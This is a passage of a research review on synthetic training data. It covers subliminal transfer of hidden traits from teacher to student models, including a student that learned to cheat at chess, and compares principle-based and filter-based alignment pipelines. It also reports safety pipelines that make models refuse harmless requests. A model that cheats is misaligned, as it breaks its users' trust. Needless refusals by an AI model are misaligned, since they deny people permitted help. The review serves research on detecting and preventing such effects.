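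The student acquired the teacher's preference even when the training text contradicted it. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences describing them as vicious or ugly, the student still chose dolphins 18 points more often. Neutral paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect, so repeated mentions of dolphins do not explain the result.

A student may acquire a different trait from the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. Students named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers when the teacher loved cats and 39% when it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. They had apparently learned the topic without the attitude. The attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65%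 of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a different trait often increases more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favours emerald can raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". A test for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss the effect.

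Some abilities also pass from teacher to student through filtered data. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on the answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a teacher steered to cheat at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. But that student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the sampled text in an ordinary dataset.

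### Does the effect depend on the training method?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, which limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its size. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

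Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that subliminal learning comes from LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the surrounding prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard system message answered "wolf" 50% of the time when tested with the same message, but only 13% of the time when tested without one. Gisler and colleagues ran their paraphrase experiment on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Nief and colleagues could not inspect, so it is unclear whether that result involves LoRA.

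*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) reported that animal preferences passed through eight further kinds of data, including lists of minerals, worked reasoning and news summaries. The strength varied widely. A preference for whales passed through the summaries almost completely, while one for giraffes did not pass at all. These tests show that many kinds of text can carry a trait, but they do not answer the LoRA argument, because every student was the same Qwen model trained with LoRA at rank 8.

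In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) responded directly to Nief and colleagues in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, the size of each training step, for all ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the lowest ranks passed on the trait most strongly. Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait when there was enough data.

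| Teacher loves | Number sequences | Training method | Student names the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 10,000 | LoRA, rank 8 | 62% |
| Cats | 10,000 | LoRA, rank 128 | 0% |
| Cats | 10,000 | LoRA, rank 128, with a penalty on large weights | 78% |
| Cats | 25,800 | LoRA, rank 1 | 87% |
| Cats | 25,800 | Full fine-tuning | 3% |
| Owls | 250,000 | LoRA, rank 256 | 96% |
| Owls | 1,000,000 | Full fine-tuning | 86% |

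Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with a lot of freedom and little data can memorise individual sequences. A low rank, a penalty on large weights or more examples makes memorising harder and favours the simpler solution of adopting the teacher's preference. At high ranks, training 40 times on 10,000 sequences had less effect than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

The effect therefore depends on the training settings, but it is not an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that produced the strongest effect. When they instead chose the rates whose models best predicted unseen sequences, as an ordinary developer might, the preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs mostly did not. Feng and colleagues did not dispute that the prompt matters. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026)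 reports that training only a model's early layers strengthens the effect at high ranks, and describes the combined influence of rank, layers, learning rate and data as an open question.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. A developer who keeps 1,000 examples therefore probably runs little risk of passing on a hidden trait this way, whichever filter selected them. Keeping several hundred thousand good examples from one teacher could strengthen the effect.

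### Does the student have to share the teacher's base model?

The effect is much weaker when the teacher and student come from different base models. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

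*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains why. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction. This shift makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same base model can reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a student with a different base model, the shift that best fits the numbers may have nothing to do with cats. Cancelling the learned shift in the students removed more than half of the effect.

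Ordinary prose can pass a preference from one model family to another, apparently through subtle clues in the wording. In one dataset, a teacher that favoured Catholicism answered everyday instructions, and a judge removed visible traces of the preference. Feng and colleagues found that about one example in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". They regenerated the data and filtered it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and students trained on the new version at LoRA rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often. A better filter can therefore remove part of the effect in prose, but number sequences contain nothing for a judge to recognise.

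A developer can avoid most hidden transfer by choosing a teacher from another family. This is not possible with methods such as Self-Align and Constitutional AI, because the model learns from its own guided or revised responses. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly for unwanted traits, but testing works only if the developer knows which traits to look for.

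Egan and colleagues offer a way to look for an unknown trait in the student's weights. They train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how the weights change each time. A trait should appear in every change to about the same extent, while the skills needed for each task vary. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. In the simplest case, this divides each direction's average by its variance. A trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1 gets a weight of 10, while a skill with an average of 3 and a variance of 3 gets a weight of 1.

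In their tests, subtracting this direction removed the animal preference and barely reduced performance on the task. A much larger change along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could discover a trait they hadn't suspected. The method needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, and Egan and colleagues gave the teacher the same instruction for all of them. A trait that appears only in certain situations might not leave a consistent enough trace.

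## Do the two remedies work better together?

Written principles and quality filters act at different points, so each can deal with errors that the other leaves. Suppose 60% of a teacher's responses are sound, written principles raise this to 85%, and a filter accepts 90% of sound responses and 20% of unsound ones. The filter alone gives a dataset that is 87% sound, the principles alone give 85%, and the two together give 96%. Adding the principles also means the filter discards fewer responses, keeping 80% instead of 62%.

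This calculation assumes that the filter catches every kind of error equally well. If one model writes the responses and judges them under the same principles, a principle it misunderstands can affect both steps. Suppose a misreading causes two-thirds of the unsound responses that remain, and the filter accepts these as often as sound ones. The combined dataset is then only 88% sound, and the misreading accounts for 90% of its errors, up from 67%. The filter has removed most of the scattered errors but kept the consistent ones, which a student model can learn as a rule.

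Models given written principles still produce some bad responses for a filter to catch. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put a written safety policy in the prompts of three models and tested them on harmful requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The average rate of unsafe responses fell from 31.5% to 19.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 23.9% to 7.5% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

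*PADMÉ* (2026) reports a human check of a filter for synthetic preference pairs. Of the 36 pairs checked that the first judge had rejected, only 14 had labels that matched the majority of human annotators, so the filter removed mostly bad labels but also some good ones. The annotators' confidence hardly changed as filtering progressed, which suggests that the filter did not just keep the easy pairs.

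### Combined pipelines from 2024

The early combined pipelines used much weaker models than those of 2026, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Their comparisons still help show what each step adds.

In *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs*, Gallego (2024) had a teacher model, Mixtral, revise its own answers under a principle, as in Constitutional AI. Each revision is paired with the original answer and labeled as the preferred response. Because revision sometimes fails, a reward model then scores both answers. By those scores, about 18% of revisions in the safety experiment were still unsafe.

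Refined DPO keeps every pair but changes its label. If the revised answer scores s_r and the original s_o, the label is either τ = s_r/(s_r + s_o), or 1 if s_r is higher and 0 otherwise. The loss is

τ ℓ(m) + (1 − τ) ℓ(−m)

where ℓ(m) is the ordinary DPO loss at margin m. This has the same form as label smoothing, except that the weight varies from pair to pair. Scores of 8 and 2 give τ = 0.8, so training stops widening the margin once the student prefers the revision with 80% probability.

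The formulas can fail when both answers get the same score. In the safety experiment, each answer scored either 0 (unsafe) or 1 (safe). If both answers are unsafe, the first formula divides zero by zero, and the second sets τ to 0, which trains the student to prefer the original answer.

The comparison with plain DPO isolates the reward model's contribution, since both students learn from the same kind of revised answers.

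| Measure | Student | Plain DPO | Refined DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | OpenHermes 7B | 94% | 98% |
| Safe responses | Zephyr 7B | 86% | 96% |
| Top score for resisting role-play | SOLAR 11B | 76.5% | 82.6% |
| Top score for objective feedback | SOLAR 11B | 74.2% | 83.1% |

Filtering made a larger difference to supervised fine-tuning, where the student has no rejected response to learn from. Filtering raised the share of safe responses from 46% to 73% for OpenHermes and from 40% to 63% for Zephyr. The safety results may overstate the filter's benefit, because GPT-3.5 supplied both the training scores and the test scores. In the role-play experiment, Mixtral was both teacher and reward model, and the responses still improved according to GPT-4's evaluation. A model can therefore catch some of its own mistakes when it scores its own responses. Gallego did not test the filter on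 answers written without a principle.

*CodecLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies its written criteria to the instructions instead of the answers. A strong model, Gemini Pro, labeled sample instructions by purpose and required skills, then wrote new instructions to match. For each combination of purpose and skills, Gemini also wrote rubrics for what makes such a task demanding, and actions that would make it harder. For a business plan, one action was to add a comparison with competitors.

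Gemini and the student, LLaMA 7B, then answer the instruction, and Gemini scores the two answers in both orders. If the average scores differ by more than 3 on a 10-point scale, the better answer goes into the training set. Otherwise the instruction goes back to be made more complex again, for up to four rounds in all. More than 70% of the final data came from the first round.

The researchers added the parts one at a time and measured how often the student's answer beat or tied with Gemini's.

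| Pipeline | Wins and ties |
|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 72.0% |
| Instructions matched to purpose and skills | 75.2% |
| With rubrics | 77.5% |
| With rubrics and filtering | 79.8% |

Rubrics and filtering each add 2.3 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 218 prompts, so each gain comes from about five prompts and could easily be chance. The table has no row for filtering without rubrics, so we can't tell whether the two gains overlap. AlpaGasus, which only filters, reached 75.2% with the same number of examples, but it uses a different filter.

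*Progressively Label Enhancement for Large Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Xu and Geng, 2024) combines the two remedies during training. For each prompt, the student writes one response as usual and another guided by three principles (being ethical, informative and helpful). A reward model scores both. If the guided response scores higher by more than a threshold, initially 0.2, training raises its probability and lowers that of the unguided response. The threshold falls over time because the two responses become more alike as the student improves.

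Below the threshold, Liu and colleagues describe the responses as similar in quality and use both, with weights. For a guided response that scores g points higher, the weight is

w = 2σ(g) − 1

and the unguided response gets −w. The formula does not really train the student on both responses, since one weight is always negative unless the scores are equal. It applies the same push as before, but more weakly. At a gap just under 0.2 the weight is 0.10, compared with 1 just above it. If the guided response scores 2 points lower, w is −0.76, and training favours the unguided response. The method thus nearly ignores ties and corrects cases where the principles made the answer worse. Lowering the threshold gives full weight to smaller differences, which a reward model is also more likely to get wrong.

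The trained Llama 3 8B had an average reward of −0.75, compared with −0.96 for DPO and −0.82 for RAFT, which samples several responses and keeps those with high scores. Human annotators also preferred the trained model's responses on a sample of 50 prompts. These comparisons are between complete methods, so they do not separate the effect of the principles from that of the threshold.

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the best-known combined pipeline, which OpenAI used in the safety training of its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It adds the relevant part of a written specification to each safety prompt, and the model reasons about the rules before it answers. A reward model that also sees the specification scores the results, and OpenAI discards those with low scores. It then removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes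 the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. OpenAI uses the same reward model in a later stage of reinforcement learning.

Unlike the student in Constitutional AI, this student also learns to recall and apply the rules. The resulting model, o1, refused harmful requests more reliably than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. But o1 is also a stronger reasoner, and the comparison does not show how much the specification or the filter contributed.

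### Newer tests of each part

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built an open version of this pipeline and tested its parts. They collected 40,961 harmful requests and wrote a policy for each of eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. GPT-4o assigned each request to its categories, and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned through the matching policy and answered. GPT-4o then rated each result from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 while preserving the variety of categories and sources.

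The table shows the share of safe responses across four tests for students trained on high-scoring examples, on medium-scoring examples, or on a random sample of SafeChain, an older dataset whose reasoning does not cite policies.

| Training data | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 from SafeChain | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| 1,000 from STAR-1, medium scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
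| 1,000 from STAR-1, high scores | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Choosing higher-scoring examples improved results by about 12 points on average, which is good evidence that the filter's ratings matter. A random sample of the 40,961 answers would have been a better baseline, because it would have shown the gain over no filtering. The 13-point gap between SafeChain and the medium-scoring examples is weaker evidence that the policies help, because the two datasets have different prompts. SafeChain also includes harmless prompts, so 1,000 of its examples contain fewer harmful requests.

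*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite comparison, keeping the filter and changing the written instruction. Each student model wrote its own training data. For harmful prompts, the researchers added an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and the model should refuse. A separate safety model, Llama Guard, removed unsafe responses, and the student was then trained without the instruction. This gave better safety results than filtering responses written without the instruction. For Qwen3 1.7B, the average of four rates (three for harmful responses and one for refusing harmless prompts) fell from 35.3% to 17.4%, while the reasoning score fell only from 64.9 to 64.4.

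The instruction helps partly because a filter can only select from the responses the student generates. If a student refuses a harmful request 5% of the time, a developer needs 20 samples on average for each usable refusal. An instruction that raises the rate to 80% cuts the average to 1.25 samples.

This saving has a cost, which Lee and colleagues express with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p be the student's original distribution, α the share of its responses that the filter accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of those accepted responses. For any training data r that contains only acceptable responses,

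KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺)

The last term is zero only when r equals p⁺, so filtering the student's ordinary responses changes the student least. An instruction usually adds to the distance. For example, if half the student's natural refusals are brief and half explain the danger, an instruction that makes 90% of them brief adds 0.37. The formula does not measure quality, and some of the added change may be worthwhile.

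Testing whether the remedies reinforce each other requires four student models trained on equal amounts of data: one with neither remedy, one with principles only, one with a filter only and one with both. None of the comparisons discussed here includes all four. Gallego's results and STAR-1 support adding a filter to principles, and ThinkSafe supports adding a written instruction to a filter, but the size of the joint effect is unknown.

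### When both steps share a mistake

Safety pipelines already show one mistake that the two remedies share, which is accepting needless refusals. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B answered 68.8% of harmless requests when the policy was in its prompt, down from 92.0% without it. A filter that checks only for safety would accept all of those refusals.

STAR-1 has a similar problem, because all its prompts are harmful and its ratings reward compliance with safety rules. When Lee and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on it, their refusal rates on harmless prompts rose from 5.2% to 22.4% and from 1.2% to 10.8%. In the STAR-1 paper, adding up to 915 harmless requests reduced the problem. The share of harmless prompts answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

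Using a different judge does not solve this if the writer and the judge work from the same policies, as they do in STAR-1, where DeepSeek-R1 is the writer and GPT-4o the rater. That setup follows Song's advice to use a judge from another model family, which is meant to remedy a judge's preference for related models. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) warns that safety principles written only as code-like rules can make a model too strict or brittle, and a judge that applies the same rules will approve the strictness.

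The risk is greater when one model does every step. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a critical essay on OpenAI's method, objects that the model helps design its own training criteria and then judges its own outputs. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Claude Opus 5 generates, rewrites and scores the training data, all under Claude's constitution. If Opus 5 misreads a section of the constitution, none of those steps provides an independent reading.

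Some filters could even favour a misreading. PolicyAlign scores prompts by how much the policy changes the student's behaviour and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The score is the average log-probability per token of the student's own response, minus that of a response written with the policy, both calculated under the student. For example, values of −0.5 and −2.0 give a score of 1.5. A high score may mean that the student has much to learn, or that the policy-guided response is badly wrong.

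### What the remedies cost

The table counts model calls for each candidate prompt, leaving out the writing of the prompts themselves.

| Pipeline | What people supply | Calls per prompt | Data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined DPO | Principle and scoring instructions | 5 | None |
| CodecLM | Sample instructions, prompt templates | 5 per round | Instructions with a small gap go back for revision |
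| Progressively Label Enhancement | Three principles, human-labelled data for initial training | 4 | None, but near-ties count little |
| Deliberative alignment | Safety specifications, prompts sorted by category | At least 2 | Low-scoring answers |
| STAR-1 | Eight policies and rating criteria | 3 | 97.6% |
| ThinkSafe | One instruction, prompts sorted into harmful and harmless | 2 | Answers that the safety model rejects |

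The total compute needed can depend more on how much data is discarded than on the number of calls per prompt. STAR-1 needed about 123,000 calls to produce 1,000 examples, or 123 per example kept. AlpaGasus, which rated existing answers, needed fewer than six per example kept. A developer who uses principles without a filter keeps every answer, but the model must process extra text in each prompt. Claude's constitution is about 34,000 tokens long, and *Constitutional adapters* uses the full text for scoring, so 100,000 scores would require the model to process 3.4 billion tokens of rules unless it can reuse earlier computation.

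Both remedies still take less time or human work than some alternatives. ThinkSafe generates its data once, before training, and on Qwen3 0.6B it took about a seventh as long as reinforcement learning with GRPO and gave better safety results. People write a few pages of rules instead of thousands of answers. They may still have to label a sample to check whether the filter works, as in *PADMÉ*, where three annotators judged each pair.
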